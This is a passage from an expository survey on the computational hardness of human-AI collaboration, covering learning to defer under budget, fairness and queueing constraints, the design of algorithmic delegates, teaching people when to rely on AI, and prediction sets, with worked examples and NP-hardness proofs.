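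The theorem also has three conditions. Every human error must be below a fraction κ of the squared score, λ must exceed κ/(1 − κ) times the largest squared length of a feature vector, and the human errors must sum to at least 1. Rescaling the data can usually satisfy the last condition, but not if humans never err. The instances in the hardness proof have perfect humans and λ = 0, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The proof also doesn't show that the problem stays hard when the conditions hold.

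Under these conditions, handing over another case always lowers the penalised loss, so the algorithm uses its whole budget. This can hurt accuracy on new cases. In one experiment, De and colleagues simulated experts who were accurate on only some eye images. The test error fell as the budget grew, then rose once humans received more images than they could score well. In a broader comparison on hate-speech tweets and three collections of eye-image scores, the greedy algorithm had a lower error than the alternatives at most budgets. Only the tweets had individual scores from several real annotators.

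De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, extended the approach to yes/no labels. They prove NP-hardness for classifiers trained with a convex loss that depends on a case's distance from the boundary. For support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin, they use a greedy algorithm that also weighs each case's human loss and can stop before the budget runs out. Let *g*(*S*) be the reduction in the machine's loss when humans take the set *S*, and *c*(*S*) the humans' loss on it. The algorithm guarantees

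$$g(S)-c(S)\;\ge\;(1-e^{-\gamma})\,g(S_{\text{best}})-c(S_{\text{best}}),$$

where γ is 1 under full diminishing returns and smaller otherwise.

With γ = 1, the algorithm is guaranteed at least 63% of the best reduction, minus the full human loss of the best set. With γ = 0.01, the 63% falls to 1%, and the guaranteed value may be negative, which is worse than handing over nothing. For ordinary support vector machines, the proven lower bound on γ shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so the guarantee weakens as the data grow. This lower bound doesn't shrink if the boundary has to pass through the origin.

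The method did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. For most of the budgets tested, it beat methods that first train the classifier on every case. These experiments used three sets of eye images and simulated experts. De and colleagues handed over at most 20% of the cases, because their theorem for linear machines requires the budget to stay below the share of the rarer label.

### Packing a knapsack

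A limit on how many cases people can take can make deferral computationally hard even when the classifier is unrestricted and there is nothing left to learn. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of case, and we know how common each kind is, how likely each label is, and how often the human is right. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that if the human may receive at most a share *b* of the cases, it is NP-hard to find the best *deterministic* classifier and deferral rule, meaning ones that treat all cases of the same kind alike.

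The classifier is the easy part, since it should give the likeliest label for each kind whatever the deferral rule does. For the deferral rule, suppose the human is always right. If kind *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of the cases and the classifier errs on a share $e_i$ of them, the task is

$$\max_{r_i\in\{0,1\}} \sum_i p_i e_i r_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i r_i \le b.$$

This is the *knapsack problem*, in which a hiker chooses items of different weights and values for a bag with a weight limit. Here, each kind of case is an item whose weight is its share of the cases and whose value is the error that the human would remove. Charusaie and Samadi show that every knapsack problem can take this form after rescaling.

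Suppose the radiologist can read half of all films, and the films come in four kinds:

| Kind of film | Share of films | Classifier's error on this kind | Error removed by deferring it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 40% | 12 |
| Q | 25% | 36% | 9 |
| R | 25% | 32% | 8 |
| S | 20% | 5% | 1 |

The classifier alone has an error of 30%. Films of kind P benefit most from a human reading, but after deferring all of them, neither Q nor R fits in the remaining 20%. Deferring P and S lowers the error by 13 percentage points. The best all-or-nothing choice is to defer Q and R instead, which lowers it by 17 points, to 13%. Choosing kinds in order of how much each film benefits from a human reading misses this combination, and with many kinds there may be no quick way to find the best one.

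If the rule can use chance, it can defer every film of kind P and each film of kind Q with a probability of 80%. The radiologist then receives 30% + 20% = 50% of the films on average, which removes 12 + 7.2 = 19.2 percentage points of error and leaves 10.8%. This is the best possible result, and finding it only requires sorting the kinds of film by the classifier's error. The rule defers films when that error is above 36%, keeps them when it is below 36%, and defers them with a probability of 80% when it is exactly 36%.

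Allowing each $r_i$ to be any number between 0 and 1 turns the knapsack problem into a linear program. But two patients with identical films may then get different treatment.

The coin matters only because each kind makes up a large share of the cases. Charusaie and Samadi prove that when the classifier is fixed and a table contains *N* distinct cases of equal weight, a deterministic rule that ranks the cases by how much the human improves on the classifier and defers from the top has an error at most 1/*N* above that of the best randomised rule.

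If a table lists every film separately, the knapsack problem is easy to solve even when cases repeat. The weights are whole numbers no larger than *N*, so dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the best deterministic rule in time polynomial in *N*. The NP-hardness result depends on shares being given as numbers with many digits. It is therefore a much narrower obstacle than the hardness result for halfspaces, which applies to ordinary tables of cases.

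### A budget and fairness together

Charusaie and Samadi's main result covers several constraints at once. One is *demographic parity*, which limits the difference between two groups in how often the system gives a positive answer. The combined system can violate this constraint even when the classifier and the human each satisfy it. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of each group and the human flags 40% of each group. If the system defers a random 10% of one group and a random 50% of the other, it flags 22% of the first and 30% of the second.

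The best randomised rule charges a price for each constraint. With a budget and demographic parity, their theorem gives three scores for each case, and the system takes the option with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{answer 0:}\quad & \Pr[y=0\mid x]\\
\text{answer 1:}\quad & \Pr[y=1\mid x]-k_f\,s\\
\text{defer:}\quad & \Pr[h=y\mid x]-k_f\,s\,\Pr[h=1\mid x]-k_b
\end{aligned}$$

Here $k_b$ is the penalty for using human time, which was 0.36 in the example with four kinds of film, and $k_f$ is the penalty for unequal treatment. *s* is positive for one group and negative for the other, and its size is 1 divided by the group's share of the population. With two equal groups and $k_f$ = 0.05, the classifier gives a positive answer when the probability is above 55% in one group and above 45% in the other. The deferral score also changes with the human's tendency to answer 1.

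With one constraint, a simple search finds the right penalty, because raising the penalty never increases the quantity being limited. With several constraints, Charusaie and Samadi's algorithm searches exhaustively over combinations of penalties. But if there are finitely many kinds of cases and their probabilities are known, the problem is still a linear program, so a standard solver can solve it in polynomial time.

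In practice, a hospital has to estimate the probabilities with trained models, then compute the rule from those estimates, which is why researchers call the method *post-processing*. Randomising avoids the knapsack problem, but it doesn't make the probabilities easier to learn. It also doesn't contradict the theorem on halfspaces, because the resulting classifier and deferral rule don't have to be halfspaces.

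Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on predictions of reoffending for 7,214 defendants, 1,000 of whom had human assessments. It produced smaller differences between racial groups than two earlier methods did, but it was not necessarily more accurate when fairness was ignored.

They also criticise methods that first mark each training case "defer" or "keep" and then train a rule on those marks. Suppose the classifier at each of two hospitals is right on two thirds of films, and the features can't be used to tell which films are difficult. The first hospital's radiologist is always right, while the second's is right only on the third of films that the classifier gets wrong. If we mark a film "defer" only when the human is right and the classifier is wrong, both hospitals mark just the third of films that the classifier gets wrong. Yet with no limit on human time, the first hospital should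 defer every film and the second should defer none.

De and colleagues rely on marks of this kind for new patients. Their algorithms use the correct answers to choose a set of training cases, then train a separate model to imitate that choice.

### Several experts with limited time

A hospital with several radiologists also has to decide who reads which film. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives each person or AI model a fixed long-run share of the cases. If we know how accurate each one is on every type of case, the best policy again uses penalties. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda_a$ from each one's accuracy, with higher penalties for those in greater demand, and sends the case to whoever has the highest result. It needs to choose at random only when there is a tie for the highest result on a type of case that occurs with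 positive probability.

Suppose a senior and a junior radiologist each read half the films, and half the films are difficult. The senior is right on 95% of difficult films and 98% of easy ones, and the junior on 70% and 96%. Splitting the films at random gives an accuracy of 89.75%. Sending the difficult films to the senior and the easy ones to the junior gives 95.5%, even though the senior is also better at easy films. A rule can produce this split by subtracting a fixed penalty from the senior's accuracy on each type of film and then choosing the radiologist with the higher result. Any penalty between 2 and 25 percentage points works.

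If every case takes one unit of time, adding experts doesn't make this allocation NP-hard. Giving *N* listed cases to experts with fixed quotas is then the *assignment problem*, which fast deterministic algorithms solve exactly. If some films take two minutes and others twenty, filling a radiologist's day becomes a knapsack problem again, although it is easy to solve when times are in whole minutes.

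Learning to use a case's features to decide whom to ask can still be computationally hard. Suppose a linear classifier works with a fixed number of experts, and the system picks the option with the highest linear score. Each comparison of two linear scores defines a halfspace. If every expert always answers 0, the system's answer is therefore a function of a fixed number of halfspaces, and Khot and Saket's hardness theorem applies.

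In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) construct surrogate losses for deferring to several experts. When a perfect system exists, exactly minimizing such a loss gives zero system error. That guarantee doesn't limit how long it takes to find the minimum.

Learning to defer can also require many expert answers, a difficulty separate from NP-hardness. Standard training needs every expert's answer on every training case, so 10,000 cases and five experts require 50,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* reduces this number by picking one expert at random for each case and asking for an answer only with a certain probability, which is high when the remaining candidate rules disagree strongly about that expert. In its experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. Its theoretical bounds are on the number of expert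 answers, not computing steps, so they don't affect the hardness theorems.

Long-run shares also don't account for how many cases are waiting at a given moment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to a system in which a language model answers questions and reports one of several confidence levels. The experts in this system are always right but slow. The best policy defers a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for an expert review and the extra waiting it causes.

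For example, suppose a wrong answer adds 20 units of loss, a review adds 1, and each round that a question waits adds 1. In each round, the expert has a 50% chance of finishing a question. Deferring the last question of the day then adds an average of 2 units if the queue is empty and 10 if four questions are already waiting. The system should therefore defer that question when the model's chance of error is above 10% if the queue is empty, but only when it is above 50% if four questions are waiting.

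If the model's accuracy at each confidence level is known, a computer can find these thresholds quickly by working backwards from the last round. Learning the accuracies is harder. The system finds out whether the model was right on a question only after deferring it and receiving the expert's review. If early results make the model look too reliable, the system may stop deferring and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate of accuracy, so the system defers more while evidence is scarce.

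Over *T* rounds with *K* confidence levels, the extra loss from not knowing the accuracies grows roughly like $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case, and no algorithm can do substantially better. This limit comes from scarce feedback, so unlimited computing power wouldn't remove it.

All these methods assume that an expert's accuracy on a given type of case stays the same however many cases she has read. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* instead lets the deferral rule respond to changes such as fatigue, though so far only with simulated experts. When the expert seems less reliable, the system decides more cases itself, so people have fewer chances to catch the model's errors.

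## What changes when the person decides whether to hand over?

In the systems described so far, software decides which cases go to a person, but with a shopping agent or a car's self-driving mode, the person decides when to hand over to the machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies AI systems of this kind, called *delegates*. A person may hand a decision to a delegate but doesn't review the result. The designer can't control when people delegate, only what the delegate does once it has the decision. Finding the best delegate is NP-hard, even if the designer knows every relevant probability and every correct answer.

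### Two partial views of the same decision

Each possible situation, or *state*, has *d* yes/no features. The person observes some of the features and the machine receives some, and the two sets may overlap. States that look the same to the person form a *human category*, and states that look the same to the machine form a *machine category*. Each state *x* has a probability *P*(*x*) and a correct action *f*\*(*x*), which is a number. Taking action *a* in state *x* incurs a loss of (*a* − *f*\*(*x*))².

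For a shopping agent, the correct action could be the highest price worth paying today. The buyer knows how urgently she needs the item and has preferences she can't fully put into words. The agent has data on market trends that it can't fully summarise for her.

In each human category *C*, the person compares her own average loss, $\ell_H(C)$, with the machine's, $\ell_M(C)$, and delegates if the machine's is lower. If she keeps the decision, her best action is the average of the correct actions in that category. The team loss is therefore

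$$\sum_{C} P(C)\,\min\{\ell_H(C),\;\ell_M(C)\}.$$

### The best shopping agent for one buyer

Greenwood and colleagues work through an example with sixteen equally likely states, which we can read as a shopping problem. The buyer can distinguish four kinds of purchase, the agent can distinguish four states of the market, and each combination has its own correct price:

| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Buyer's price | Buyer's loss |
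|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |

The buyer can't see the market, so she pays the average of the row. For purchase A, that average is 12, and her loss is (16 + 144 + 784 + 144)/4 = 272. For purchase C, she is always right.

A designer who ignores the buyer's choices would have the machine pay the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. This general machine's loss on purchase A is (36 + 144 + 0 + 100)/4 = 70. Its loss is 78 on B, 590 on C and 70 on D. The buyer therefore delegates A, B and D and handles C herself.

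The machine never handles purchase C, yet the 40s in that row raise its prices in markets 1, 2 and 4. If the designer averages only over A, B and D, the prices become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. The buyer delegates the same three purchases as before, and the team loss falls by about 90%:

| Purchase | General machine | Team with general machine | Specialised machine | Team with specialised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
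| A | 70 | 70 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| B | 78 | 78 | 14.22 | 14.22 |
| C | 590 | 0 | 1,048.89 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Mean | 202 | 54.5 | 267.56 | 5.33 |

The specialised machine is the best possible delegate for this buyer, although on its own it is worse than the general one.

### Design as a choice of categories

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate always has this form. The designer picks a set *R* of human categories for the machine to serve, and in each machine category *K* the machine takes the average correct action over the states that belong to *R*. The whole design problem is then to find the set that minimises

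$$\sum_{C\notin R} P(C)\,\mathrm{Var}(f^*\mid C)\;+\;\sum_{K} P(K\cap R)\,\mathrm{Var}(f^*\mid K\cap R).$$

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and *K* ∩ *R* is the set of states in *K* that the machine serves. The first sum is the person's loss on the categories she keeps, and the second is the machine's loss on the others. A good choice leaves the person with rows where the correct action hardly varies, like purchase C, and gives the machine rows that resemble each other.

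Four human categories can form only sixteen sets, so a computer can try them all. But if the person observes six binary features, she has 64 categories, which can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets.

### How much a general machine can lose

The gap between a general machine and the best delegate can be arbitrarily large. Greenwood and colleagues show this with an example of two kinds of purchase and two markets, where all four combinations are equally likely. Depending on the market, the correct price is 0 or 1 for purchase A and 0 or *N* for purchase B.

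When *N* = 101, the general machine pays 0 in the first market and 51 in the second, so its loss is 1,250 on either purchase. The buyer keeps A, where her own loss is 0.25, and delegates B, where her own loss would be about 2,550, so the team loss is about 625. A machine built only for purchase B pays 0 in the first market and 101 in the second. It is always right about B, which leaves a team loss of 0.125. As *N* grows, the team loss with the general machine increases roughly like *N*²/16, while the team loss with the best delegate stays at 0.125.

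A company that wants people to use its machine as often as possible can also do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the correct prices are 10 and 11 for purchase A, and 0 and 21 for purchase B. The buyer's loss is 0.25 on A and 110.25 on B. She will use the machine for both purchases only if its loss on A is lower than hers, so its prices must be very close to 10 and 11. Its loss on B is then at least 90, but still lower than the buyer's. She delegates both purchases, and the team's average loss is more than 45. A machine designed only for purchase B would reduce that average to 0.125.

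### Why finding the best delegate is NP-hard

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest *clique*, a group in which everybody knows everybody else. The problem is NP-hard even if each of the *N* people knows exactly *k* others. For example, suppose four people sit around a table and each knows both neighbours but not the person opposite. The largest cliques are then pairs of neighbours.

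The next step gives each pair of acquaintances a weight of 1/(*k*(*N* − *k*)) and each pair of strangers a weight of −1/(*N* − *k*). (The printed proof divides by *N* − *k* + 1, which counts each person as their own stranger, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.) The *density* of a group is the sum of the weights inside it divided by its size. At the table of four, acquaintances have a weight of 1/4 and strangers −1/2. Two neighbours have a density of 1/8, while any three people, or all four, have a density of 0.

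The densest group is always a largest clique. If a group contains two strangers, removing one of them takes away at most *k* positive weights, which total at most 1/(*N* − *k*), and at least one negative weight of magnitude 1/(*N* − *k*). The group's total weight doesn't fall, but the group gets smaller, so if its density was positive, it becomes denser. Repeating this leaves a clique, and larger cliques are denser than smaller ones.

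The last step builds a table of correct actions, with one row for each person and two columns for each pair of people. In a pair's first column, the two people's rows contain numbers of size $\sqrt{|w|/2}$, where *w* is the pair's weight, and every other row contains 0. The two numbers have the same sign if the people know each other and opposite signs if they don't. The second column is the first with the signs reversed.

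Each row of this table averages zero and has the same variance, so the human delegator does equally badly in every row. The machine benefits from serving two rows together when their entries agree, and suffers when they conflict. If all states are equally likely, the loss from serving a set *R* of rows works out as

$$\frac{N-1-2\cdot\text{density}(R)}{\text{number of states}}.$$

The best delegate therefore serves exactly the rows of a densest group, so a fast way to design it would find largest cliques quickly.

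Unlike the knapsack result for a limit on human time, this result doesn't rely on probabilities with many digits, but it concerns only the exact optimum. The density of a clique is at most 1/(2(*N* − *k*)), so in a table with 100 rows where not everybody knows everybody, a machine that serves a single row has a loss at most about 0.5% above the best possible. The proof doesn't settle whether a fast method can always get close to the optimum, whereas Khot and Saket's theorem on halfspaces rules out even a weak approximation.

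"Fast" here means polynomial in *n*, the number of states, because the input lists every state with its probability and correct action. Since *d* yes/no features produce *n* = 2<sup>*d*</sup> states, a fast algorithm can still take time exponential in the number of features. With 30 features, the list has about a billion entries, and just reading it takes about a billion steps.

### When the best delegate is easy to find

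Greenwood and colleagues give a test for recognising a perfect team that takes time proportional to the number of states. If the correct action varies within a human category, the person can't be perfect there, so the machine has to serve that category. She can handle any other category herself without error. The test then checks that, within every machine category, all the states the machine has to serve have the same correct action.

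For halfspaces, finding a perfect pair is the hard part. When the person decides whether to hand over, no flat boundary restricts the machine's actions or the categories the person keeps, so there is no credit assignment problem.

The optimum is also easy to find when the problem is *separable*, meaning the correct action is the sum of a part *u* that depends on the human category and a part *w* that depends on the machine category. The two categories must also be statistically independent, apart from any features they share, and the probabilities can't have too many digits. Linear functions of independent features are an example.

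Suppose four equally likely purchases have *u* = 0, 1, 5 and 14, and the market's part *w* has a variance of 4. The buyer knows *u* but not *w*, so her loss is 4 on every purchase. The machine knows *w* but not *u*, so its average loss is the variance of *u* among the purchases it serves. The best set of any given size consists of neighbours in the sorted list, which leaves few sets to check:

| Purchases served | Buyer's contribution | Machine's contribution | Total loss |
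|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 2.125 |
| 0, 1 and 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All four | 0 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The best delegate serves the purchases with *u* = 0 and *u* = 1.

The problem is also easy when one side has only a fixed number of private features, which the other side can't see. The shared features split the problem into parts that we can solve separately. If the person has few private features, each part has few human categories, and a computer can try every set of them.

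If the machine has few private features, its design in each part is a short list of *m* numbers, one action for each machine category, so each design is a point in *m*-dimensional space. For each human category, the designs that would persuade the person to delegate fill an ellipsoid. With *h* human categories, the ellipsoids divide the space into at most about *h*<sup>*m*</sup> regions, and the person delegates in the same categories for every design in a region. For 64 human categories and *m* = 2, this leaves thousands of sets of categories to check instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

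### Redesigning from observed use

Designers rarely have the full list of states, so a more natural approach is to release a general machine, see where people use it, and rebuild it for those cases. For example, a company might find that customers use its flight-booking agent only for personal trips, and then retrain it without business trips.

Greenwood and colleagues study repeated rounds of this process. Each round only requires computing, for each machine category, the average correct action over the cases the person handed over. Retraining on those cases can't raise the team loss, and neither can the person's new choice of when to delegate. Since there are finitely many sets of categories, the process eventually stops.

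In the example with sixteen states, the buyer delegates A, B and D to the general machine, and one round of retraining on those three gives the best delegate. One round also closes the unlimited gap in the example with *N*, because the buyer uses the general machine only for purchase B.

But the process can stop at a local optimum. In the separable example, the average of *u* is 5, so the general machine has zero loss on the purchase with *u* = 5 and losses of 25, 16 and 81 on the other three. The buyer keeps those three, so retraining on the one delegated purchase changes nothing, and the team loss stays at 3 instead of falling to 2.125. To reduce it, the designer would have to build a machine for purchases that the buyer does not currently delegate. Greenwood and colleagues give an example in which redesign ends with a machine that takes actions of 0.3 and 0.85 in its two categories, while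 the best delegate takes 0.9 and 0.1.

They also tested the process on random linear functions with independent features. As the number of features grew, the final loss came close to the best possible, although the process often missed the exact optimum. It found the optimum in 39% of 1,000 random problems when the person and the machine had one feature each, and in 52% when they had six each. The rate was lowest, at 26%, when the person had six features and the machine had one, and highest, at 86%, when the machine had six and the person had one.

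These results are encouraging, but all the test problems were separable, so an efficient algorithm could have solved them directly. The results provide no evidence about how redesign performs on the problems that make the general task hard.

The model also assumes that the person's ability stays the same from one redesign to the next. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner whose skill depends on how much she delegates. Compared with working without AI, her losses can be lower at first but higher later, because she ends up less skilled. A better AI can delay the point at which her losses become higher, but it also makes more learners settle at a low level of skill. If a person's skill falls this way, she will hand over more categories, and each redesign will fit the machine to her new habits.

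### Do people know when to delegate?

Greenwood and colleagues assume that the person knows, for each category, whether the machine does better than her. She might learn this from experience or from other users. They note that real people also like to keep control and may be biased for or against algorithms. A designer could model a preference for control by assuming that the person delegates only when the machine beats her by some factor, but the theorems might not hold under that assumption. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's choices about AI agents also reflect the value they place on doing an activity themselves, which a measure of decision errors does not capture.

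People can also be wrong about what a machine does well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people predict a language model's performance on some questions after seeing it succeed or fail on another. People generalise in consistent ways, but the models' abilities don't follow the same pattern. Where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can therefore do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them.

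### Choosing what to teach

One can also leave the AI unchanged and teach people when to rely on it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) does this with a small set of worked examples. In the paper's model, a person starts with a habit, such as relying on the AI whenever she feels unsure. Each example shows her a case and whether to rely on the AI there. She applies that advice to all sufficiently similar cases and keeps her habit for the rest. The task is to choose the examples that leave the fewest errors.

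A reduction from *set cover* proves that a general version of this task is NP-hard. In set cover, for example, a conference needs interpreters for a list of languages and wants to hire as few people as possible. The reduction turns each language into a test case and each interpreter into a possible lesson, which covers the cases similar to it, here the languages that the interpreter speaks. The AI is wrong on every case and the person would be right on every case, but she always uses the AI by default. A lesson corrects her only on the cases it covers. The smallest set of lessons that removes all errors therefore corresponds to the smallest team of interpreters that covers every language.

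Their practical method is greedy, adding whichever lesson removes the most remaining errors. Suppose that within the area each lesson covers, the same advice is best for every case, and that the person learns exactly how far each lesson applies. Then lessons have diminishing returns, and the greedy set *D* satisfies

$$L(D)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)L(D_{\text{best}})+\frac1e\,L(\varnothing),$$

where *L* is the loss on the teaching data, $D_{\text{best}}$ is the best set of the same size and ∅ means no lessons. If a person makes 100 errors without lessons and the best set would cut this to 20, the greedy set leaves at most about 49.

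The method works well on simulated people who learn exactly as the model assumes. In a test on small photographs, four lessons raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, compared with 97.9% for someone who always made the best choice about using the AI. But the method needs information about where the person tends to make mistakes. In another simulation, 30 lessons left accuracy 6.4 percentage points below the ideal with this information and 13.5 points below without it, compared with 16.7 points below with no lessons.

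### What people learned

Real people learned less reliably. Mozannar and colleagues had 150 crowdworkers answer questions about Wikipedia passages, either themselves or by pressing a button to use an AI's answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 received nine lessons chosen by the greedy method and, after each one, wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. A second group received lessons chosen by LIME, an older method that highlights the words behind a model's answer. A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

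The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Group | Overall score | When answering themselves | When using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy lessons | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| LIME lessons | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

People with greedy lessons got better at recognising when to answer for themselves. But they used the AI's wrong answers more often than the group without lessons did, so the two groups' overall scores were about the same. This comparison puts the lessons at a disadvantage, because the group without them had the benefit of seeing the AI's answers.

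Only 25 of the 50 people with greedy lessons and 14 of the 50 with LIME wrote down the right rules, such as "the AI is good at soccer". In the greedy group, those who found the right rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. More attentive people may be better at both finding the rules and answering questions, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference.

Half the participants missed the point of the examples, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write out the rules. They tested the lessons with real AI models whose answers participants could see. Participants spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs were 77.2% accurate without lessons and 82.6% accurate with them. The lessons made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was about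 20 percentage points more accurate than people alone.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the lessons on exam questions had failed. It found that the model's errors did cluster in certain subjects, so there were patterns to teach. But the method for finding and describing these clusters often produced vague or inaccurate rules, and asking a stronger language model to describe the errors usually worked better.

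They also argue that team accuracy is a poor measure of what people learned. Someone may know that the AI is probably wrong and still use its answer because she can't answer the question herself. So they asked 20 people to judge, before and after the lessons, whether they would use the AI for each question. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at anticipating its failures. Everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no group without lessons, so practice may explain some of the gain. The lessons also misled people on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct judgements fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied rules meant for other kinds of question.

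## Is it easier if the person keeps every decision and the AI only informs?

A designer can also leave every decision to the person and have the AI only supply information beforehand. The radiologist then has to read every film, but there is no deferral rule to train. The system still has to choose what to tell her, and making the best choice can be NP-hard too.

### Narrowing the options

One design shows the expert a short list of possible answers, called a *prediction set*, and asks her to choose from it. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, study which list to show. For a case with features *x*, the best set *S* maximises the chance that the expert picks the right label:

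$$g(S\mid x)=\sum_{y\in S}\Pr[y\mid x]\cdot\Pr[\text{expert picks } y\mid x,\,y,\,S]$$

The expert must choose a label from the set. De Toni and colleagues justify this restriction with an earlier experiment by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, in which people did worse when they could choose other labels. They seldom found the right answer when the set lacked it, and more often got a case wrong even though the set contained the answer.

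With two labels, choosing which labels to show the radiologist is the same problem as learning to defer. A set containing only "pneumonia" or only "no pneumonia" makes the decision for her, and a set with both labels leaves it to her. If one halfspace picks the single label and another determines when to show both, finding a good pair of halfspaces is the problem that Mozannar and colleagues proved hard. With more labels, there are also sets of intermediate size, and choosing among them is hard even if the designer knows every probability in the formula.

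The usual way to build prediction sets is *conformal prediction*. It scores each label, typically by the classifier's confidence, and includes those that score above a threshold. It calibrates the threshold on past cases so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method doesn't account for which labels the expert tends to confuse.

De Toni and colleagues show why this matters with three labels, which we can read as lung diseases with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the patient has disease 1, the radiologist picks each disease equally often. When the patient has disease 2 or 3, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks disease 1. If the set leaves out some diseases, she chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before.

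| Set shown | Right if disease 1 | Right if disease 2 | Right if disease 3 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| {1, 2} | 50% | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 33% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| {2, 3} | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A conformal predictor that ranks diseases by probability can show only the first three of these sets. The best set leaves out disease 1, the most likely one, because the radiologist is poor at recognising it and often mistakes the others for it. Every patient with disease 1 then gets a wrong diagnosis. The objective is average accuracy, so it adds no extra penalty for these errors.

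### Why the best set is hard to find

The NP-hardness proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique, as the proof about delegates did. Each of *N* people becomes a label, and all labels are equally likely. If the true label is Ann, the expert is equally likely to pick Ann or any person in the set whom Ann doesn't know, and she never picks Ann's acquaintances. Her accuracy is then

$$g(S)=\frac1N\sum_{y\in S}\frac{1}{1+s(y)},$$

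where *s*(*y*) is the number of people in the set whom *y* doesn't know. A clique of *k* people gives an accuracy of *k*/*N*, since the expert is right whenever the clique contains the true label.

No set gives a higher accuracy than the largest clique. Suppose a set contains people who are strangers to each other, and we remove the person with the most strangers in the set, *s* of them. The sum loses 1/(1 + *s*), but each of those *s* strangers now has one fewer competitor, which adds at least 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)). Together, these gains at least make up for the loss. Repeating this step until no strangers remain leaves a clique with an accuracy at least as high as the original set's. At the table of four from the proof about delegates, the accuracy is 1/2 for two neighbours, for three people and for all four.

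The best accuracy is therefore the size of the largest clique divided by *N*, so even an approximate answer is hard to find. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a clique within a factor of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest. De Toni and colleagues conclude that with *L* labels it is NP-hard to get within a factor of $L^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best accuracy. A factor of *L* is easy to achieve, because showing only the most likely label gives an accuracy of at least 1/*L*. In the worst case, a fast algorithm can guarantee little more than that.

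Trying every possible set of labels is easy when a task has 16 labels, because there are only 65,535 sets, but with 100 labels there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

### A greedy search for sets

De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy method that runs in time proportional to *L*⁴. It estimates the expert's accuracy with a given set of labels from the classifier's probabilities and a table of how often the expert confuses each pair of labels. For each *k*, it starts with an empty set and adds the *k* most likely labels one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest estimated accuracy. It then returns the best set found in any round. Each round ends with the *k* most likely labels, so the search covers every set that a conformal predictor with the same ranking could show. The result is therefore at least as good as the best of those sets, according to the estimate.

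The method can still miss the best set. In the example with three diseases, every round starts by adding disease 1, so the search never tries {2, 3}. It returns all three diseases, with an accuracy of 49% instead of 60%.

Greedy sets did better than conformal sets in experiments. De Toni and colleagues simulated an expert from the mistakes that real people made on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. At the highest noise level, the simulated expert alone was right 60.3% of the time and the classifier 79.2%. Conformal sets raised the expert's accuracy to 86.0% and greedy sets to 87.4%. At the lowest noise level, the two methods tied at 95.7%. The greedy method's lead was larger on an artificial task with ten labels, where the classifier was 70% accurate and the weakest expert 38.2%. Conformal sets raised that expert's accuracy to 73.4% and greedy sets to 78.2%. Trying every set gave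 no improvement over the greedy method in these tests.

The simulated experts followed exactly the model of confusion that the greedy method assumes. De Toni and colleagues compared this model with real people's choices from conformal sets. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but it followed the same trend as the threshold changed.

### Highlighting a few features

An AI can also leave every decision to the person and only point out a few facts in a long file. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and shows the person at most *k* of them. They prefer this to a machine-written summary because the person can verify actual entries from the file and combine them with what she already knows.

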